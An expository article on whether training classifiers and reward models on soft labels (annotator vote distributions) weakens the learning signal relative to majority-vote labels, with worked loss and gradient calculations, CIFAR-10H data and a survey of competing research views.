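# Does training on soft labels weaken the learning signal?

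## Hard labels, soft labels and the claim in dispute

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from examples that come with answers. Human annotators usually supply the answers by looking at an image or reading a sentence and choosing a category. Annotators make mistakes, and some items have no clear answer, so dataset makers often give the same item to several annotators, who often disagree. Developers commonly train the model on the most popular answer and drop the rest. The alternative is to train on the whole spread of answers, which researchers call a soft label. Defenders of soft labels object that keeping only the most popular answer throws information away. Critics reply that a spread-out target gives the model a weaker signal to learn from.

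### One photograph, three targets

If three of five annotators label a small, blurry photograph "cat" and the other two label it "dog", a developer can make three different training targets from their answers.

A majority-vote label keeps only "cat". The target is (1, 0), with all the probability on cat and none on dog. It is one kind of hard label, which is any target that treats a single class as correct. A vote of 5 to 0 produces the same target, so once the votes are gone, nobody can tell from the target whether the photograph was blurry or sharp. Majority voting also needs a rule for ties, and Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, break them at random in their mathematical model of the labelling process.

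The soft label for the photograph is (0.6, 0.4). These numbers are the annotator distribution, meaning the share of annotators who chose each answer.

All-annotations training does not aggregate the annotations. The photograph appears in the training set five times, three times with the hard label "cat" and twice with the hard label "dog".

Soft labels can also come from other sources. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a scheme in which each annotator states probabilities instead of picking one class. Label smoothing, a common training trick, mixes each hard label with a small amount of the uniform distribution and ignores the votes. It might turn "cat" into (0.95, 0.05) whether the annotators split 3 to 2 or 5 to 0. Below, "soft label" means the annotator distribution unless otherwise noted.

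### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and calibration

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the target. The standard loss is cross-entropy. For each class, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned, weight it by the probability in the target, and add up the results:

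H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) ln q(c)

Here p is the target, q is the model's prediction, and the sum runs over the classes c. Suppose the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the photograph. The loss against the majority-vote label is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The loss against the soft label is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or about 0.984, nearly all of it from the two votes for dog.

All-annotations training gives five losses for the same prediction, three of 0.105 and two of 2.303. Their average is again 0.984. The soft label and the five separate labels therefore define the same objective if every item has the same number of annotators (otherwise items with more votes count for more). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a similar equivalence for a method that draws one vote at random at each pass through the data. Its expected loss equals the soft-label loss, and only the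 noise in the individual steps differs. So the choice of training target is between the majority label and the full distribution of votes.

Cross-entropy has an awkward property with soft labels, which is that it never reaches zero. A model that predicted (0.6, 0.4) exactly would still have a loss of 0.673, the entropy of the votes themselves. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that floor:

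KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln [p(c) / q(c)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

For the prediction (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) trains with cross-entropy and tests with KL divergence, which is consistent because H(p) does not depend on the model. Raw training losses are a poor way to compare hard and soft labels because cross-entropy cannot fall below H(p). A higher loss under soft labels may reflect only the disagreement among the annotators.

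| Model's prediction (cat, dog) | Cross-entropy, majority-vote label | Cross-entropy, soft label | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.511 | 0.673 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.105 | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.010 | 1.848 | 1.175 |

All three predictions give cat the highest probability, so they have the same accuracy, but the hard-label and soft-label losses rank them in opposite orders. For the blurry photograph, the best predicted probability of cat is 1 under the majority-vote label and 0.6 under the soft label.

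Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the photographs to which a calibrated model assigns "cat" with probability 0.9, about 90% should turn out to be cats. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

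ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

If a model gives cat a probability of 0.9 on each of a hundred photographs, and annotators voted 3 to 2 for cat on every one, its measured calibration depends on what counts as correct. If the majority-vote label counts as correct, the model is right on all hundred, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1, and it looks underconfident. If a prediction counts as correct when it matches a randomly chosen annotator, the model is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.3, and it looks badly overconfident. A model that gave cat 0.6 would have an ECE of 0.4 by the majority standard and zero by the annotator standard. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022), a position paper on disagreement in language data, calls calibration to the human majority "theoretically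 and empirically problematic" for this kind of item.

ECE can also hide errors by averaging them. If we add a hundred sharp photographs that every annotator labels as cats, and the model gives all two hundred a 0.8 probability of being cats, its ECE against the annotators is zero because they answer "cat" 80% of the time overall. Yet 0.8 is wrong for every photograph. KL divergence, which compares the prediction with the votes item by item, is above zero for each of them. A low ECE is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a model can tell contested items from clear ones.

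### CIFAR-10H

Testing any of this requires a dataset with many votes per item, but most image datasets have only one label per image. The experiments in later sections rely heavily on an exception, CIFAR-10H. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as an extension of an older benchmark, CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, among them cat, dog, deer, horse, ship and truck. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which was one reason to use them, since people rarely disagree about sharp pictures. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the 10,000 test images. Each participant categorised 200 images. After the researchers removed 14 people who failed the attention checks, 511,400 judgments remained, an average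 of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63.

A soft label based on fifty votes is much steadier than one based on five. If 60% of all possible annotators would answer "cat", the share in a random panel of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 in a panel of 51. Researchers can also discard votes at random to study the effect of smaller panels. However, the training set is small. The other 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 have a single label each, so training on the human votes is limited to at most 10,000 images, minus those held back for testing.

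The amount of disagreement in the dataset depends on how one counts it. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found the annotators unanimous on 3,565 of the 10,000 images, or 35.7%. Cheng and colleagues put the share at more than 80%, probably because they had recoded the ten-way task as ten yes-or-no tasks ("cat or not?"). When an image has votes only for cat and dog, the annotators still agree on the other eight tasks. If the votes on every contested image were split between just two classes, the annotators would be unanimous on 87% of the yes-or-no items.

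Most of the disagreement is slight. With 51 annotators, one stray click ends unanimity. Singh and Pakrashi measure disagreement by the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 when the votes are unanimous to 1 when they are spread evenly over all ten classes. The average for CIFAR-10H is 0.075, and most of the contested images fall well below it. A 3-to-2 split like the blurry photograph's would score 0.29.

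Most images in CIFAR-10H are easy, and their hard and soft labels are nearly identical. Finding no difference on average across the whole dataset is therefore weak evidence about images that divide people, so researchers who want to study those images have to select them. Singh and colleagues sorted the images into ten bands by entropy and took up to 200 from each. This gave them 1,103 images rather than 2,000, because some bands had fewer than 200. Cheng and colleagues saw little difference between majority-vote and all-annotations training on the full dataset, then tested 441 images on which at most 90% of the annotators agreed.

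### Four questions inside one claim

The learning signal is what a label contributes to training. It includes the size of each update to the model, the noise in those updates, and the information each label adds. These do not always change together, so the claim that soft labels weaken the signal is easier to test as four separate questions.

Soft labels can make each update smaller. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and the size of each step depends in part on the gap between prediction and target. A model that starts out undecided, at (0.5, 0.5), is far from the hard label (1, 0) and close to the soft label (0.6, 0.4). This is the intuition behind the claim that soft labels dilute the learning signal, and it follows largely from algebra. But the algebra doesn't establish that the larger step is better, since for the blurry photograph it moves the model towards a certainty that two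 in five annotators would dispute.

A model trained with smaller steps may still be as accurate in the end. Finding out takes experiments and a decision about how to score the model. Hard evaluation compares the model with one correct answer per item, while soft evaluation compares it with the annotator distribution. For their survey *Learning from Disagreement*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues trained models with competing methods on several datasets and found that the ranking of the methods depended critically on which form of evaluation they used. Singh and colleagues point out that when annotators split 60–40 on an item, a model that confidently predicts the majority answer may gain accuracy while matching people less well. Which score deserves more weight depends on why the annotators split. Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation among plausible answers.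 Hard evaluation is the right standard for the photograph if the two votes for dog were slips, but it rewards a model for false confidence if the picture is ambiguous.

Another question is whether developers who use soft labels learn less per annotation they pay for. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments, or three quarters of a cent per judgment and about 38 cents per image. The money spent on the whole dataset could have bought one label each for roughly half a million images. The cost of repeated votes counts against soft labels only when a developer has yet to spend the money and is choosing between five votes on one photograph and one vote on each of five. A developer who already has five votes on a photograph needs to know only which target makes the best use of them, and majority voting requires repeated votes too. Plank hypothesizes that richer labels might reduce the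 number of items a model needs.

Most of the experiments concern classifiers, whose predictions are the end product, and Singh and colleagues say that their results cover only classification. This leaves open whether a model trained on soft labels is less useful when its job is to train another model. A reward model has this job. It scores responses, such as a chatbot's answers, and a second model learns from the scores. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons between pairs of responses, and people often disagree about which response is better. A reward model that closely matches human opinion could therefore leave too small a difference between the scores of a good response and a poor one for the second model to learn efficiently.

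## Three views of what soft labels do to training

The worry about reward models is one version of a broader view that soft labels weaken the learning signal. The opposite view is that soft labels add useful information. A third view is that the effect depends on the annotators, the evaluation and the assumptions about labels built into the model. Much of the dispute is about whether a dissenting vote is a mistake or a considered judgment.

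### The case that soft labels dilute supervision

Four separate arguments support this view, and a developer could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

The simplest view is that a soft label puts a contested item close to the boundary between two answers, where a small error flips the result, while a majority-vote label leaves a wide margin. This argument seems to have no published defence in exactly this form, so it is reconstructed here. No classifier fits its targets perfectly, so suppose that a model's probability for "cat" always ends up within 0.15 of the target. If the target is 1, the model gives cat at least 0.85 and answers "cat". If the target is 0.6, the probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, and below 0.5 the model answers "dog". The argument assumes that the errors are equally large under both targets, which only experiments can settle.

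Two papers on training reward models from preference data come close to this argument. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) argues that clear preferences contain a pattern the model can generalise and ambiguous ones do not. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But *Two Minds Better Than One* identifies ambiguous pairs by how much the model's loss on them fluctuates during training, and *Learning Guarantee* creates them by corrupting labels in a simulation, so its ambiguous pairs are noisy by construction. Neither paper defines ambiguity by annotators' votes.

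Another argument is that disagreement contains mistakes, and a model trained on soft labels learns them. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe building a dataset for reward models at NVIDIA, and warn that noisy annotations could confuse a model about what earns a higher score. In their first round of ratings, agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 on a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random choices between two responses would agree 50% of the time.

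The argument is strong when items have a right answer. If five annotators label such an item, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, the soft label gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.2 on average, but the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Majority voting therefore removes most of the mistakes that the soft label keeps. Majority voting removes far fewer if the annotators make the same mistake, for instance because they all misread the instructions.

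Repeated labels also use money that could pay to label new items. In an example from *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a budget of 12,000 annotations covers one label on each of 12,000 items or three on each of 4,000. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) gives theoretical and experimental support for labelling more items once each when examples are cheap, annotations are expensive and the workers' quality is above a threshold. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) makes a similar recommendation for human ratings of machine translations, because rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. That study, however, used the ratings to compare finished systems, not to train them.

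*Who and What?* (2026) endorses collecting many annotations per item but acknowledges that this can be a problem for research groups with little funding. Majority voting also needs several annotations, so the cost argument is a case for collecting only one annotation per item.

The remaining argument starts from what the system is for. A content moderation system has to either remove a post or leave it up. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) give the most careful published version of the argument in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to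 train a model that applies its content policy. If its annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the company should fix the problem before training on the labels.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines can reduce disagreement. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

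| Instructions to the group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed hate speech guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance. Since the short definition produced no more agreement than the request for personal feelings, the agreement seems to have come from the detail in the guidelines. This is good evidence that a soft label can reflect vague instructions as well as an ambiguous item.

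Röttger and colleagues' paper is weaker evidence for majority voting in general. They support training on a single answer because a policy determines that answer, and majority voting serves only to cancel annotators' errors in applying the policy. Without a policy, that justification no longer applies. They regard neither annotation paradigm as superior, and they say that collapsing descriptive annotations into one label defeats the purpose of collecting them. The broader claim, that any system which must choose should learn the majority's choice, is an inference that goes beyond their paper.

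### What developers throw away

Published accounts of how companies train chatbots often fit the dilution view. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta asked annotators to choose the better of two responses to a prompt and grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta used only pairs with the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. It did this for both its reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

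A 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues had already used a similar rule, which is quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use preference data. Bai and colleagues included a comparison only if the crowd worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option available, and they gave every included comparison equal weight.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected at least three ratings of each response on a five-point scale. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, they recruited two more annotators, and they kept the three annotations that agreed most. They then dropped the samples on which the remaining annotators still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In all, the team and its contractor excluded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because removing conflicting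 ratings automatically raises agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a larger successor, also filtered out outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement.

Meta filtered by strength of preference, which a single annotator can report, while NVIDIA filtered by spread, which is how much several annotators' judgments of the same response vary. If five annotators all find one response marginally better, the soft preference label (the share who preferred that response) is 1, but a rule like Meta's would discard the pair. If three annotators strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the votes split 60–40 even though nobody has a weak preference.

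Strong disagreements of this kind are fairly common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several judgments per pair, MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2 with the discarded annotations restored. They found that annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref's examples and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

The strength of a preference carries some information about how much annotators agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on HelpSteer3 that set aside one annotator's judgment of a pair. When the other annotators all preferred the same response, stronger preferences predicted more agreement from the one set aside. The test did not establish that the steps on the strength scale are equally large or that a stated strength can serve as a probability, so a developer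 cannot assume that "slightly better" means that 60% of people would agree.

These practices show what developers believe about weak and contested pairs, but they do not compare soft labels with majority votes. A developer who deletes a pair gives it neither kind of label. Wang and colleagues set their two-point threshold as a compromise, acknowledging that annotators may disagree because of subjectivity or individual preference as well as error.

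### The case that soft labels inform

Defenders of soft labels hold that the best target for a contested item reflects the disagreement among annotators. Singh and colleagues state this position most directly, arguing that when annotators disagree for legitimate reasons, the distribution of their labels is the correct target and the majority label distorts it.

If the annotators are a random sample from a population in which 60% would answer "cat", the soft label averages 0.6 for a panel of any size and settles closer to 0.6 as the panel grows. The majority-vote label is "cat" about 68% of the time with a panel of five and about 93% of the time with a panel of 51. As the panel grows further, that share approaches 100%, even though only 60% of the population would answer "cat". *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a related point from Narimanzadeh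 and colleagues, that majority voting moves the estimated mean away from the population's because it always discards the less popular opinions.

The claim needs to be more precise. On this argument, the correct target is the distribution of opinion in the population, and a panel's votes are only an estimate of it. Singh and colleagues sometimes treat the votes as the truth and sometimes as an estimate, a difference that matters when the panel is as small as five.

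One of their supporting steps is also mistaken, though the case for soft labels does not depend on it. They say that minimising the KL divergence the other way round, KL(q‖p), would make the model put all its probability on the most popular class. But both versions reach zero only when the prediction matches the votes, so for votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both have the same optimum. The two can lead to different predictions when the model cannot match the votes exactly.

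Defenders rightly point out that a deployed system can still choose after training on soft labels. A model that has learned (0.6, 0.4) can answer "cat", and the developer can decide afterwards how to turn probabilities into actions. A moderation system could remove a post automatically when the model predicts that 95% of people would find it hateful, and send one with a prediction of 60% to a human reviewer. If training on majority labels has moved both predictions closer to 100%, the two posts are harder to tell apart.

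Singh and colleagues acknowledge that repeated annotation is more expensive, but they blame its scarcity partly on convention. Researchers collect single labels because the usual training methods are designed for them, and the methods are designed that way because the data have single labels. They recommend using several annotators by default for contested judgments such as toxicity, politeness and preference. They point to gains on a politeness dataset with an average of only 6.7 annotations per item, which answers the objection that soft labels need huge panels. The gains don't show whether spending the same money on labeling new items would have helped more.

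Zhang and colleagues dispute the assumption that dissent is mostly error. They listed reasons why annotators prefer different responses and used the list to classify contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. Errors such as fabricated facts contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The exact shares are uncertain because a single disagreement could have several causes, and because the researchers who classified the pairs agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

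### Perspectivism and its critics

The argument for keeping annotators' votes has grown into a movement in annotation research called perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists gather many judgments but may still combine them into one label, by voting or by discussion among experts. Strong perspectivists keep the separate judgments throughout training or evaluation. Cabitza and colleagues say the easiest way to do this is to repeat an item in the training set once for each vote, which is all-annotations training.

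Cabitza and colleagues apply their argument beyond matters of taste. In one radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. In a study of emotion recognition, the average rater agreed with the majority less than half the time. A majority label can therefore be a poor match for every individual's judgment. The radiology example is less clear-cut, because a patient either has a disease or does not, and radiologists who disagree with the majority may be wrong. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the majority may be wrong too, since the real experts can be a minority on hard cases.

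Soft labels only partly satisfy this programme. A soft label of (0.6, 0.4) records that 40% of annotators dissented, but not who they were. Fleisig and colleagues argue that an annotator from a community affected by an item may know more about its context than the rest of the panel. If the dissenters on a possibly hateful post belong to the group it targets, a perspectivist may want to know that, but the soft label doesn't include it. Some perspectivists therefore model annotators individually or in groups.

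Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, accept the premise that every annotator's view is valid for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. For hate speech, they think the premise may be inappropriate because it gives equal standing to every position on sexism or racism. Whether a post offends someone is a fact about that person, but they think deciding whether it is hateful requires a theory of hate. Adding up the votes shows only how many annotators were offended, and developers may mistake that for a measure of whether the post is hateful. The objection applies equally to majority-vote labels, since the majority may be racist.

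Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but find that its practitioners seldom state how much disagreement is acceptable. Some limit is needed, since a painting of a bird could reasonably be labelled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". They also warn that researchers will make limited use of perspectivist methods until they can maintain data quality without discarding dissent. They suggest measures such as including control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree and checking whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. Both catch careless annotators without penalising anyone for a minority view.

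Röttger and colleagues point out that capturing a representative distribution of beliefs for a single item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, from the population of interest. They cite one study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. Most datasets have far fewer votes per item, so their soft labels are only rough estimates of what the population believes. And if annotators are free to give their own opinions, a developer has no reference answer for telling a real difference in belief from a mistake.

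### The case that it depends

The conditional view accepts points from both sides and holds that soft labels have no single effect on training. Fewer people argue for it outright, but much of the literature points towards it. Plank, who favours keeping annotators' votes, leaves open whether the better method depends on the properties of the task.

The number and quality of annotators matter together. Suppose everyone who looks at a photograph sees a cat, but each annotator clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The soft label then averages 0.9 instead of 1. If only 60% of people see a cat, the same error rate changes the average from 0.6 to 0.58. Careless clicking therefore distorts soft labels most on clear items, where a majority vote of five annotators gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. On contested items, the errors barely change the soft label, while a majority vote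 discards real disagreement. A developer could reasonably prefer majority votes for clear items and soft labels for contested ones in the same dataset.

The Uma survey found that methods rank differently under hard and soft scoring, so the choice of evaluation matters. Fleisig and colleagues note, following Plank, that most perspectivist papers still score their models against aggregated labels. They say this is because models usually give one answer, and researchers have few ways to judge a single answer other than comparing it with the aggregate. Perspectivists may therefore be understating their case when they report accuracy against the majority.

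Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that Meta's approach to Llama 3 wastes annotations because dropping ties loses samples and merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information. They propose turning grades into numbers between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie and perhaps 0.75 for "slightly better", and training on these as soft labels.

Their case assumes that the annotators' numbers, on average, equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess of 1,197 pounds was one pound below the true weight. Averaging cancels errors only if people err in both directions, so the method needs annotators to use the scale as intended. Liu and colleagues would therefore tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75%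 of the population would prefer the response. If annotators use the phrase for a 55% preference instead, the targets are biased, and adding annotators will not correct the bias. Cheng and colleagues find that majority voting can be more robust when the model assumes the wrong process for producing the labels.

### Where the predictions differ

Soft and hard labels are identical on items where the annotators are unanimous, so nobody expects results on those items to differ except through what the model learns from other items. Few people dispute that a model trained on the votes should match them better, since its loss rewards this. A lower KL divergence from the annotators' votes is therefore weak evidence against the dilution view, whose holders mostly care about other outcomes.

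Accuracy on contested items is a better test. If soft labels leave the model too close to the boundary between answers, it should choose the majority's answer less often than a model trained on majority votes. Singh and colleagues would expect little or no loss in accuracy. On the conditional view, the result should depend on why annotators disagreed, and a study that mixes annotators' mistakes with real ambiguity could find no average difference even if both effects are large.

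Using more careful annotators should also help to distinguish the views. If the trouble with soft labels is that they contain mistakes, they should come to do about as well as majority votes as annotators become more careful. If disagreement carries information, soft labels should keep an advantage even with careful experts, because the experts will still disagree on some items.

According to the cost argument, a fixed budget is better spent on one label for each of 12,000 items than on three for each of 4,000, even if the smaller set keeps every vote. Plank hypothesises that a model needs fewer items when the labels are richer, which would support the smaller set. The recommendation in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* depends on the workers' quality, so the better choice could differ between pools of annotators.

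For chatbots, discarding weak or contested pairs implies that a reward model learns more useful scores without them. Liu and colleagues expect a reward model to learn better from finer grades and some ties. Zhang and colleagues worry that standard reward models score one response much higher than the other even when people are divided, and that a chatbot trained on those scores learns to serve a single perspective. A reward model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For instance, it could produce large, useful gaps between scores on pairs where people have no common preference.

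## How strongly a soft label moves the model during training

The dilution argument is easiest to check for a single training step, because a short calculation gives the size of the step under each kind of label.

### Prediction minus target

Before it outputs probabilities, a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

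q(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j)

Here z(c) is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all the classes. Putting this into the cross-entropy formula gives

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) z(c) + ln Σ exp z(j)

because the target probabilities also add up to 1. Now take the derivative with respect to the logit for one class, k. The first term contributes −p(k). The second contributes exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), which is q(k). The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the target:

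∂H/∂z(k) = q(k) − p(k)

Gradient descent changes the model's weights to lower the loss, so it pushes each logit in proportion to p(k) − q(k), scaled by a learning rate the developer chooses. The same formula applies to hard labels, soft labels and reward models. For reward models, q is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response.

Three annotators called the blurry photograph a cat, two called it a dog, and the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The majority-vote label pushes the cat logit up by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the soft label pushes it up by only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each label pushes the dog logit down by the same amount as it pushes the cat logit up, so the soft label's gradient for every weight in the network is a fifth as large.

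The dilution view is right that the soft label gives a smaller push in this step, and the push is smaller because the annotators' votes partly cancel. If each of the five annotators' labels produces its own gradient, three push the cat logit up by 0.5 and two push it down by 0.5, so the average is (1.5 − 1.0) / 5 = 0.1. The majority-vote label pushes harder because it counts the two votes for dog as votes for cat.

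The comparison also changes as the model becomes more confident:

| Model's probability of cat | Push on the cat logit, soft label | Push on the cat logit, majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

When the model predicts 0.9, a soft label of 0.6 pushes the prediction down three times as hard as a majority-vote label of 1 pushes it up. The soft label gives the larger update whenever the prediction is above 0.8. Compared with majority-vote labels, soft labels therefore produce smaller updates when the model is undecided and larger ones when it is overconfident.

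*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) contains a formula that separates the two effects. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) derives it for label smoothing, but the algebra holds for any two-class target (1 − ε, ε). If t is the cat logit minus the dog logit, then

soft-label loss = (1 − 2ε) × hard-label loss + ε ln(2 + 2 cosh t)

For the photograph, ε is 0.4, the share of annotators who dissented. The first term is then the ordinary hard-label loss at one fifth of its strength. The second term is lowest when the two logits are equal, so it pulls them together, and the pull grows with the model's confidence. When the model gives cat a probability of 0.5, the second term contributes nothing, so the push towards cat is one fifth of what a hard label would give. At 0.9, the first term pushes the cat logit up by 0.02 and the second pushes it down by 0.32, for a net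 push of −0.3.

If annotators disagreed equally on every item, a developer could offset the first effect by raising the learning rate. In practice, ε varies from item to item and is zero when annotators are unanimous, so clear photographs keep their full-size updates and contested ones have less influence early in training. That is probably not a defect, since the annotators were less sure about the contested photographs.

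The factor of five applies only to a model that already splits its probability evenly between cat and dog. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1. For that model, the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.95 under the majority-vote label and 0.65 under the soft label, a reduction of about a third. Nearly all of the early update goes toward ruling out classes such as truck, ship and horse, which the annotators agree are wrong.

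### Why the majority-vote label never stops pushing

The loss under the majority-vote label is −ln q(cat), and its push on the cat logit is 1 − q(cat). This push is above zero for any finite logits, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. Widening the gap t between the two logits therefore always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite optimum. The gap has to be 2.2 for a probability of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the same behaviour with more classes, where hard labels push the margin between the correct logit and the others to grow indefinitely while the gradient fades.

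The soft label has a definite stopping point, at t = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In practice, the logits usually stop growing because training ends, a penalty on large weights (weight decay) offsets the gradient, or similar photographs with the opposite label lower the model's confidence. Soft labels don't prevent this growth on clear items, because a unanimous vote still produces the target (1, 0). More than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H have unanimous votes. The two kinds of label differ on contested items late in training, when only the majority-vote label keeps raising the model's confidence.

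### Noise in the updates

A developer can also train on one vote at a time, drawing one of the five at random at each step. Write the drawn vote as e_y, a vector with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The gradient is q − e_y. Its average over the votes is q − p, the soft-label gradient, but individual steps scatter around that average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give the expected squared length of a step:

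E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − ‖p‖²

The first term on the right is the squared length of the soft-label gradient. The rest, 1 − ‖p‖², is noise from drawing a single vote, and it depends only on how the annotators' votes were split.

For the photograph, ‖p‖² is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the noise term is 0.48. When the model gives cat a probability of 0.5, either vote produces a squared gradient length of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The soft-label term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and adding the noise term gives 0.5, matching the identity. When the model gives cat 0.9, the squared length is 0.02 for a cat vote and 1.62 for a dog vote. The average, weighted by the votes, is 0.66, which equals the soft-label term of 0.18 plus the noise term of 0.48.

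When the model's prediction is evenly split, 96% of the squared length of a single-vote update is noise. Single votes produce larger steps than the soft label, but later steps undo most of that movement, so gradient size is a poor measure of how much a label contributes.

Majority voting avoids this kind of noise too, since the target stays fixed during training, but the label still depends on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would answer "cat", the soft labels from random panels of five push an undecided model towards cat by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The majority-vote labels push it by 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The soft label's push is slightly stronger relative to its noise, with a ratio of mean to standard deviation of 0.46 against 0.39. If 90% would answer "cat", the majority-vote label has the higher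 ratio, 5.3 against 3.0, because a panel of five then almost never picks the wrong class. Neither label is therefore always stronger by this measure.

Much of the theory about noise comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" network assigns. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) treats a hard label as a single-sample estimate of the true class probabilities, and CIFAR-10H as an attempt at a better estimate. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a 2021 analysis by Menon and colleagues argued that soft labels can improve learning because they vary less than hard ones, provided that the teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the lower variance follows directly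 from the law of total variance, and objects that Menon and colleagues' analysis did not explain why a less variable loss should make the student more accurate.

Soft labels can produce smaller gradients and still speed up learning. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which made distillation popular, reports that soft targets with high entropy make the gradient vary much less between training cases, so the student can often use a much higher learning rate and much less data. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on the method, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean note that the gradients from soft targets "tend to be much smaller" than those from hard ones, so they reduce the weight of the hard labels when they train on both. In one of their experiments, a speech model trained on 3% of the data classified 57.0% of test frames correctly with both soft and hard targets, but peaked at 44.5%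 with hard targets alone.

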